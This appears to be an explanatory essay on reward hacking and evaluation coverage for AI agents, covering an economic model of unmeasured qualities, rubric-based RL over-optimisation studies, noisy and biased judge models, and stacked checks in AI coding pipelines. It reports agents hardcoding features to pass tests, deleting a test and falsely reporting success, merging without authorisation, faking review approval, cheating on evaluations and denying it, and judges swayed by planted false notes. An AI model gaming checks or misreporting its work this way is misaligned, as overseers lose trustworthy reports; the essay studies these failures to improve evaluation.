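Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after a policy required nursing homes to disclose certain measures of quality, their scores improved on those measures and worsened on unreported ones, as predicted. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they moved effort from some parts of care to others.

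### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents. They start from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny:

1. The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluators measure fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
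4. The agent has a limited amount of effort.
5. An agent with T tools has at least T + α × T(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality to get right. Each tool adds one dimension, and a fraction α of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output suits the next.

They also assume that the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these effective weights:

measured quality: λ × weight in the score + (1 − λ) × true value

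unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × true value

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent pursues the score rather than what its user wants. Each extra unit of effort on a quality improves it less than the one before.

Their main proposition compares the agent with an ideal one that has the same total effort available. The agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the ideal one does, and usually puts in less, so the total value of its work falls short of the best possible.

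The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true value, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. An agent gets the most from its effort when the last unit spent on each quality brings the same weighted return. If it gave an unmeasured quality more than the ideal effort, it would also have to give every other quality more than the ideal, because none has a lower ratio. The total would then exceed the effort available, so no unmeasured quality gets more than the ideal effort.

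The proposition compares the agent with an ideal one, so it doesn't show that adding an evaluator does harm. Showing that would mean comparing the same agent under more and fewer evaluators, which requires numbers.

### Five qualities and a hundred units of effort

Suppose a piece of work has five qualities, the agent has 100 units of effort, and the output on each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent's behaviour depends 80% on the score and 20% on the true value of the work. The score gives each measured quality a weight of 1, equal to its true value. A measured quality then has an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and an unmeasured quality of the same value has a weight of 0.2. Because output is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so a measured quality gets 25 times as much effort as an unmeasured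 one.

The table compares two cases. In one, all five qualities are equally valuable. In the other, the fifth is worth five times as much as each of the others. No evaluator measures the fifth quality in either case.

| Qualities measured | Effort on the fifth, equal values | Total value, equal values | Effort on the fifth, worth five times | Total value, fifth worth five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
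| 0 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 86.2 | 53.9 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 16.7 | 47.2 | 45.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 17.9 | 32.5 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 19.4 | 24.8 | 40.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 40.2 |

When the values are equal, measuring four qualities instead of two raises the total from 17.9 to 20.9, so the work improves overall. But effort on each quality still unmeasured falls from 1.9 to 1.0.

When the fifth quality is worth five times as much as each of the others, the same two evaluators lower the total from 42.2 to 40.2, because effort on the fifth falls from 32.5 to 20.0. The gain turns into a loss once the fifth quality is worth about 3.6 times as much as each of the others. The effect of adding an evaluator, even a perfectly accurate one, therefore depends heavily on what stays unmeasured.

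The team would see only improvement, as coverage rises from 40% to 80% and the combined output on the measured qualities rises from 11.4 to 17.9. If the team instead measured only the fifth quality and scored it at its true value, the total would be 51.4.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this point. In its model, resources are limited and the agent's objective covers only some of the attributes that people value. If the objective covers the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good, and the agent wastes nothing, small gains on the objective also benefit people. But other attributes may matter more as the situation changes, and people then have to update the objective.

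They also show that a fixed, incomplete objective eventually does unlimited damage if the trade-offs between attributes keep getting worse and an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. In the five-quality example, the damage is limited because output on a quality never drops below zero.

Wang and Huang suggest calculating the ratio of effective weight to true value for each quality before deployment, to find where an agent will cut corners. Nadaf (2026) turns this idea into a coverage check in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models. The check flags qualities the evaluation barely measures, but only if somebody has listed them. The ratio also can't rank unmeasured qualities, because it is 1 − λ for all of them. In the example, it is 0.2 whether the fifth quality is worth as much as the others or five times as much.

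### Whether more tools mean less coverage

Under the fifth axiom, if every pair of tools interacts, an agent with ten tools has 55 qualities to get right, and one with 100 tools has 5,050. If measuring each quality costs at least some fixed amount, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero as tools multiply. Wang and Huang think budgets nearly always grow more slowly than that, because connecting a new tool costs about the same each time, while testing it with every existing tool costs more each time.

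The arithmetic is right, but it depends on each new tool interacting with a fixed share of the others. If each tool interacted with only five others, the number of qualities would grow in proportion to the number of tools, and an evaluation budget could keep up.

Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion of effort grows without bound, but this does not follow. Their proof assumes that distortion rises whenever coverage falls, while the main proposition shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. Suppose a team measures one quality per tool and none of the interactions, with equal values and the same weights as before. With ten tools, coverage is 18% and the agent achieves 75% of the best possible value. With 1,000 tools, coverage falls to 0.2%, but the agent achieves 98%. Each unmeasured quality has little weight, but there are so many of them that the agent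 spends most of its effort on them.

One possible solution is a single judge model that grades the whole result, so nobody has to list the interactions. A single score can steer an agent well if it rises with every quality in proportion to its value, even though, as Wang and Huang object, it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. The harder problem is that the judge can't reward qualities it doesn't detect. In economics, *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* shows that combining enough informative measures can remove the distortion of effort entirely.

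Wang and Huang leave a direct test to future work. They propose giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

### When total effort can change

The model fixes total effort, so any effort the agent adds to one quality must come from another. If an agent could buy unlimited effort at a constant price, its effort on each quality would depend only on that quality's own weight. A new evaluator would then take no effort away from the unmeasured qualities, and total effort could only rise. The unmeasured qualities would still get less than the ideal effort, so the main proposition would still hold.

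If the two new evaluators in the harmful case also led the agent to work 10% harder, the total value would not fall, but effort on the fifth quality would still drop from 32.5 to 22. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A team could do something similar by giving a separate agent its own budget for accessibility.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, observed that agents can neglect unmeasured qualities even when effort is not scarce. They asked two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour through a demonstration page, and any correct rebuild would pass them all. The agents could run the tests in 12 of the 18 runs.

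Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, the agents used the tests and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11 runs, the agent wrote at least one of four main features directly into the demonstration page, where nobody could reuse it. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, and reported that it had finished.

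Even runs that kept the library had smaller omissions. All three Claude runs without access to the tests included a publishable package file and 10 or 11 unit tests that the agent wrote itself. None of the six Claude runs with access included either.

Every run ended by the agent's choice, before it reached a time or usage limit. The tests seem to have changed what the agents counted as finished, so raising those limits might not have helped. The experiment covers only one task, with three runs per agent in each condition, so it does not show how common the problem is.

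Kadam compared techniques for improving code at equal budgets, which is closer to the model's assumption. One technique repeatedly revised code using feedback from a program that counts quality issues. It beat choosing the best of several attempts only on that program's counts, and a judge model rated its code lower for every model tested. It also lowered correctness by up to 9.94 percentage points on one benchmark, though no technique measurably changed correctness on newer problems that the models could not have seen in training.

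### What the agent would do unmeasured

The table's best results come from measuring nothing because it assumes that, apart from the score's influence, the agent values each quality exactly as its user does. Real agents often value them differently. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the agents without access to the tests left 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours missing or wrong.

An agent may also not know what its user wants. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), code written from unstructured requests failed an average of 21.54 of 33 hidden tests. Failures fell to 11.38 when participants described the required behaviour in detail, but only to 19.67 when they listed just constraints and assumptions. A clear specification can therefore direct effort to a quality that no evaluator measures.

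If the agent would have ignored the fifth quality anyway, adding evaluators can't reduce the effort it spends there. In that version of the example, going from two measured qualities to four raises the total from 16.6 to 20.0, even though the neglected quality is worth five times the others. Adding evaluators does overall harm only if there is a valuable quality that the agent would have worked on without being measured on it.

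Some evidence suggests that agents do attend to unmeasured qualities. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five commercial coding agents and from matched human contributors through review, merging and 90 days of maintenance. Taken together, the agents' code had fewer signs of security weakness than the human code, and no agent's code needed more maintenance per line. Ordinary unit tests rarely measure either quality. But the study compared agents with people, so it can't show how adding evaluators affects an agent's work.

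### How strongly the score pulls

λ is an input to the model, and the size of the harm depends on it. If the score drove 20% of the agent's behaviour instead of 80%, adding the two evaluators in the harmful case would lower the total by less than 0.1. The fifth quality would still get less than the ideal effort, as it does for any λ above zero.

A team can change λ, for instance by using a score as one input to a decision instead of the deciding factor. Instructions may also matter. When Ma and colleagues told the agents to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", the Claude agent kept all four features in the library in all three runs, compared with only one of three under a looser prompt. The prompts also differed in other ways, and the GPT-5.5 agent bypassed the library under both.

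The harmful case also assumes that each new evaluator increases the total weight on measured qualities. This is plausible when a gate requires every check to pass, because each check is another demand on the agent. But if a team averages its evaluators' results, each new one reduces the weight of the others. Suppose the total weight stays at 2, so that four measured qualities get 0.5 each instead of 1, and the unmeasured fifth quality is worth five times as much as each of the others. Going from two measured qualities to four then raises effort on the fifth from 32.5 to 41.0 and total value from 42.2 to 47.4.

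## Experiments in which scores rise and quality does not

In the five-quality example, the measured scores improve while the total value of the work falls. To see whether this happens to real models, researchers need a second measure of quality that has no influence on training. Several teams have run experiments with such a measure.

These experiments test for over-optimisation. Early in training, doing better work is usually the easiest way to raise a score, so both quality and score rise together. As the easy improvements run out, more of each further gain comes from the evaluator's errors or from sacrificing qualities it doesn't measure. The score keeps rising, but quality levels off and may then fall.

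According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that true quality rises, peaks and then declines as optimisation against a learned reward model continues. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. This fits the evidence that judges share errors, since training can still exploit any error shared by the whole ensemble.

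### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for over-optimisation in training with rubrics. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that a judge model credited to the answer.

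Some runs used a weak, cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 test questions each in medicine and science. The panel's verdicts never affected training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both.

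At each of these checks, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge, first check to last | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. With the strong judge, this share showed no upward trend. For two larger models trained with the weak judge, the share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not confined to the smallest model. A team that tested GPT-4o-mini only before training would have measured its 83% agreement correctly but had no warning that the share would rise.

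A language model sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require a drug's dose and main side effect when the answer gives only the dose. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

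The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A second judge from another company might therefore tend to make the same kinds of mistake as the first.

As an outside check, the researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers.

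| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of what it had gained. It still finished well above its starting point, so on this measure training with the weak judge helped overall. But the training score gave no reason to stop at step 200, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

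Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

### A sound judge with an incomplete rubric

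Using a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. The researchers compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 questions. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The next table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

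| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including things, such as facts, disclaimers or headings. Those criteria carried about 90% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried less than 9%. During training, answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. As the coverage model predicts, the trained model improved on what the rubrics measured and got worse on much of what they left out.

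Using the strong judge instead of the weak one shrank the fall in the overall rating by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding criteria that penalise errors and padding would prevent the remaining fall.

HealthBench did not reveal this problem, probably because it also grades with rubrics. The trained model's HealthBench score rose by about ten points, but judges working without a rubric rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly worse overall than the original model's. The drop was 0.24 points on these questions and 1.02 on the study's own.

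The judges without the rubric used reasonable criteria for quality, but these favoured the original model's shorter answers. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer.

The reference panel also consists of models, which may share mistakes. On a standard accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally, the panel's unanimous verdicts and the strong judge each scored about 80 out of 100 against the verdicts of human experts, and the weak judge scored about 75. Some of the 15–28% of credit that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore reflect panel error. A constant rate of panel error would not explain the rise from 39% to 65% under the weak judge. Each setting had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance.

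### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues found the same divergence in newer models and tested a remedy. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured quality every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per word. They report scores only for test questions that had not appeared in training.

In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. According to the stronger judge, the model was worse at step 600 than at step 240.

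The remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. A stock layout that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" then earns its reward only some of the time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Subject and period | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
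| Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, best score | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Science, average of steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have produced a model about ten points better than the late average of the best dropout run. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower late average than dropping none, possibly because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

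Near-duplicate criteria weaken the remedy. If two criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time, so a shortcut that satisfies both still earns a reward on three steps out of four. Dropping similar criteria together raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Adding a reworded version of an existing criterion to a rubric may therefore just make an existing shortcut earn a reward more reliably.

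Most settings had only one run. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medicine with half the criteria dropped. Its two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The medical gains of up to three points could therefore be due to chance, though the seven-point gain in science is harder to explain that way.

### Planting known biases

When a judge's errors arise naturally, nobody knows exactly which ones the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known errors to the reward. They took an ordinary judge's score and added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular layout and praise of the answer itself.

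They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bonus on two datasets, one of health questions and one of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell.

Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It generally began sooner when, early in training, answers with the feature were more likely to be good, perhaps because training then reinforced the feature along with the good work. Self-praise tended to accompany worse answers and took the longest to emerge in both datasets. A short training run may therefore show no sign of a bias that the model would exploit in a longer one.

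The researchers also trained models without the bonus, so they could measure how much harm it did. Ordinary training on the health questions raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

An extra evaluation can miss this kind of damage. On the instruction-following data, the self-praise bonus reduced the score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 33.3 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by a judge model, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge happens to give higher scores to the habits such models pick up.

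They also tested ways to find when exploitation began. An AI agent that compared answers from early and late in training located the start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six runs. The experiments used one small model, and a planted bonus is probably easier to detect than a natural bias.

### Whether a noisy judge can still pick the better agent

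Many teams use judge models to choose between versions of an agent, which is easier than grading each output correctly. Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, argues that even a very noisy judge can choose well. TensorZero, which published the article on its site, sells evaluation tools and so benefits if readers agree.

The difference between two agents' average scores equals the true difference in their quality plus the difference in the judge's average error on each. Random errors cancel out as the number of graded outputs grows. Detecting a gap half as large between the agents takes roughly four times as many graded outputs.

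Suppose 60% of agent A's outputs and 50% of agent B's are sound, and a judge passes 70% of sound outputs and 40% of faulty ones. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is sound by only 1.75, so the judge is poor at screening single outputs. But in the long run it will pass 58% of A's outputs and 55% of B's, which ranks the agents correctly. The middle column below shows how often A gets the higher pass rate.

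| Outputs graded per agent | A wins, same error rates | A wins, judge passes 50% of B's faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 18% |
| 4,000 | 99.7% | 3% |

In the last column, B's faulty outputs are more convincing and the judge passes half of them. B then has the higher pass rate in the long run, 60% to 58%. More data makes the team more confident in the wrong choice, because averaging removes random error but not bias.

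The simplest version of the argument assumes that the judge's average error is the same for both agents. Mishler points out that the argument still holds if the errors differ, as long as they don't favour the worse agent by more than its true disadvantage. Mishler also warns that giving polished outputs extra credit can break this condition when one agent's outputs are more polished than the other's.

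TensorZero compared an automated judge's scores with true results on five tasks, using 25 versions of an agent for each. The judge picked the better of two versions 97% of the time in a grid-navigation game, 87% in the word game Wordle and 64% in the two hardest tasks. In Wordle, the correlation between its scores and the true results was 0.41 across single games and 0.96 across the versions' averages. These are good results for cheap evaluators, but a team choosing its next release usually compares versions that are close in quality, which are harder to rank.

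In *GAUGE*, Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared a judge's ranking of 25 customer-service agents with a ranking based on whether the agents had completed the tasks. The two rankings correlated at 0.94. The judge preferred the worse agent in less than 1% of pairs whose success rates were far apart, but in 31% of pairs whose rates were within 10 percentage points, though the margin of error for that second figure was wide, at about 12% to 50%. Among the better agents, more than half of the pairs were within 10 points of each other.

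Bodhwani and colleagues also found that rating a single conversation as satisfactory was no evidence that the agent had done what the customer asked. Three people rated 150 conversations for customer satisfaction. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory, compared with 57.3% of all 150.

### When a judge's errors change with the agent

Teams often keep the same judge when they upgrade an agent so that scores remain comparable. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether a fixed judge makes the same errors on each version. The main study covered 35 coding agents that had all attempted the same 250 real software issues. Three judge models read each issue and patch and decided whether the patch fixed the problem. Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests.

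The false-pass rate depended heavily on which agent had written the patch. It ranged from 7.5% to 95% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and from 2% to 69% with GPT-6 Sol. All three judges tended to pass a larger share of the faulty patches from better agents. On the same issues, their false-pass rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the top half of the agents than for the bottom half. A follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent found the same pattern, which also fits Iyengar's finding that ordinary tests passed a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs.

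Li had chosen 20 pairs of older and newer versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three judges. In eight of them, the judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. In one upgrade of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of issues solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges.

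A judge confidently preferred the worse agent in customer service, though no judge did so in coding, where tests showed which agent was worse. On a set of retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The written policy told agents not to use a tool and address the customer in the same turn. Claude often broke this rule, but the official scoring ignored the violations. The judge may have been right under the policy, but a team that cared about completed tasks would have chosen the worse agent by relying on it.

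One might try to correct the new version's score using the judge's error rates on the old version. The standard correction is

corrected success rate = (judged pass rate − false-pass rate) / (sound-pass rate − false-pass rate)

In the earlier example, the judge passes 60% of B's outputs when it is too lenient with B's faulty work. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on A gives (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40), or 67%, although only 50% of B's outputs are sound. The small denominator magnifies any change in the error rates. In Li's data, this correction increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons less accurate. A team that follows Husain and Shankar's advice to measure a judge's two error rates therefore has to remeasure them on each new version.

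Some of Li's results are more favourable to judge models. The judges ranked the 35 agents roughly as the tests did, which supports Mishler on broad comparisons. Judges and tests differed on whether a change was significant in 11 of the 60 comparisons (18%), compared with about 33% in simulations where the judges' errors did not depend on the version. The judges' actual errors mostly favoured the newer version. This helped them detect improvements, since many upgrades were real improvements, but it also made them overstate the size of the gains.

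The tests are imperfect. When a separate model reviewed a sample of patches that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, it disagreed with the test result on 23% of them. This rate was no higher for better agents, so test errors don't seem to explain the pattern, but no human experts have checked the patches. The judges also saw only the issue and the patch, and judges that can run the code might make different errors.

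Adding judges helped most when they were biased in different directions. In the customer-service data, requiring three of four judges to approve reduced the error in the comparison to 2.7 points for airline tasks and 0.5 for retail. In the coding data, all three judges were biased in the same direction, and averaging their stated probabilities reduced the typical error only from 3.8 to 3.0 points.

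Li recommends evaluating both versions on a random sample of tasks, with either the tests or experts, and using the judge's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. With 80 coding tasks, adding those verdicts narrowed the margin of error by about 5%.

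## Stacked checks in software written by AI agents

Li's experiment gave the judges only an issue and a patch. In a working pipeline, a judge model is often also told that the tests passed, and a person who opens the pull request sees both the test results and the judge's verdict. Later checks then depend on earlier ones, so a single mistake can affect several verdicts.

### One change through the pipeline

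Suppose the agent again submits the login patch that accepts a single space.

The two tests run first, and both pass. For this to show that the original fault is gone, their inputs must represent every password that the routine wrongly accepted, and the agent must have left the tests as the team intended.

The judge model then reads the engineer's description, the patch and the agent's note that all tests pass. If it assumes the password handling is correct, it may concentrate on naming, layout and comments. Its approval then mostly reflects the patch's style and is very weak evidence that the patch handles passwords correctly.

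The test pass and the approval both depend on the same description, and the approval depends partly on the test pass, but the merge gate counts them as two pieces of evidence. A person who glances at the pull request sees a summary, often written by the agent, with a tick beside each check, and has to trust that it is accurate.

The patch was merged even though nobody cheated and every check worked as its designer intended. An agent that later builds a password-reset page may copy the same faulty comparison, because code that has passed review looks like a safe model to follow.

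### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Open-source maintainers decide which patches to merge into their projects, so their reviews provide a separate check on whether patches that pass automated tests are acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some patches broke other code, and some worked but were poorly written.

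Unlike human contributors, the agents in this study could not revise a rejected patch. They also dated from 2024 and 2025. Still, treating the pass rate as the share of patches ready to merge would have overestimated that share by a factor of about two.

The benchmark's tests also rejected good work. Before OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model had not solved them consistently. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests. Some tests required a particular implementation that was not specified in the issue, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the audit covered only these harder problems. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

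OpenAI's other reason was that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes, which suggests the fixes were in their training data. An agent can pass a test for a feature it wasn't asked to build only by guessing, remembering or cheating, so a very high score on a benchmark with such tests is suspicious.

### How often agents undermine the checks

A pipeline also relies on agents to report their work truthfully and to leave the checks in place. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce (2026) measured how often agents fail to do so in ordinary use. They studied about 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and the rest from Transluce's own work. A judge model checked the sessions for overselling, which means claiming more success than the session supports, and for monitor evasion, which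 means weakening tests or review without permission. It classified a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production.

| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

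The headline figure of about 2% therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both sources, the rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour. The two groups may differ in users, tasks and models, and the study can't separate these causes. The team designed its judge to avoid false positives in severe cases, so the judge may have missed some real cases.

In one session, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted the test and reported that the conversion was complete. Other agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved work. A false claim of approval is especially harmful in a stack of checks, because the next person or agent may treat it as the result of a real review.

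Laboratory tests find higher rates of cheating, partly because the test conditions encourage it more. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models unseen software problems in an environment where they could not access the answers. Nearly every model still searched for them, and the attempts clustered on the hardest problems, where retries also produce the largest share of false passes. Gui argues that models learned to do this in training environments where such searches succeed.

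The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the models tried to cheat in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit it when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning also missed some cases, so the institute's staff checked runs by hand before publishing any capability results.

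*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 leading models. The rates varied with the training that developers give a model after its initial training on text, so capability alone does not determine them.

An added check can catch much of the obvious cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set up programming tasks that made cheating easy and compared several ways of detecting it against human review. A judge model was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and tests hidden from the agents added very little.

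### Automated reviewers err in both directions

Recognising an obvious cheat is easier than deciding whether a genuine attempt at the code is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. The models had to judge whether each solution met the written requirement without running the code. They often rejected correct code, and they made more mistakes when the prompt also asked them to explain the problem and fix it.

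Many teams ask their reviewers for that, because an agent needs to know what to change. If the code was already correct, the agent must either dispute the objection or change good code to satisfy it. Such false alarms can make a checking loop do more harm than good. Jin and Chen propose testing both the original code and the reviewer's fix before accepting the objection, so that a mistaken objection need not lead to a change. Most of the models they tested are now old, and short functions are easier to test than changes to a large codebase.

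Judges that can run the code can still be swayed by false claims about the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges, giving them the full record of an agent's work and the ability to run programs, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed every item three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the process with one added sentence, which falsely stated that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Depending on the judge and the dataset, this overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work overturned about one in ten.

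In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. They changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations, while the two open-weight judges did so less often. Giving a judge more tools or time may therefore not help if it also receives somebody else's verdict.

On four of the five datasets, judges were more easily persuaded to reject sound work than to approve faulty work. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where false claims of success did more damage. Brown and colleagues suggest that a passing test in the record may be harder to argue away than weaker evidence, though the judges may also have seen this popular benchmark in training. If the first explanation is right, judges reviewing code are more easily misled into approving faulty work than into rejecting sound work.

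In a separate experiment with one judge, asserting a conclusion in the note had far more effect than asking the judge to check. Naming a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as filler text. A team could therefore give its reviewer the raw test output without saying that the change has been "approved" or "pre-screened".

### When a pass weakens the next check

If a gate requires every evaluator's approval, adding an evaluator can only make the gate stricter, as long as the other verdicts stay the same. This no longer holds if a later judge defers to earlier results.

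Suppose a judge model rejects 60 of every 100 faulty patches, so 40 get through. The team then adds a quick scan before the judge, and the scan passes 80 of the 100. If the judge is as strict as before and its errors are independent of the scan's, it rejects 60% of those 80, and 32 get through. But if the judge's input now includes "scan passed" and this halves its rejections, it rejects only 30% of the 80, and 56 get through, compared with 40 without the scan.

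The team added an evaluator, required both to pass, and let through 40% more faulty work than before. Each merged patch now has two passes instead of one. In this example, the scan does net harm once the judge reverses more than a sixth of its rejections. That is within the range of reversals that Brown and colleagues observed, but their notes were confidently false, and a real scan result is usually weaker and often right. A strong first check also limits the harm. If the scan passed only 37 of the 100 faulty patches, no more than 37 could be merged, even if the judge approved everything.

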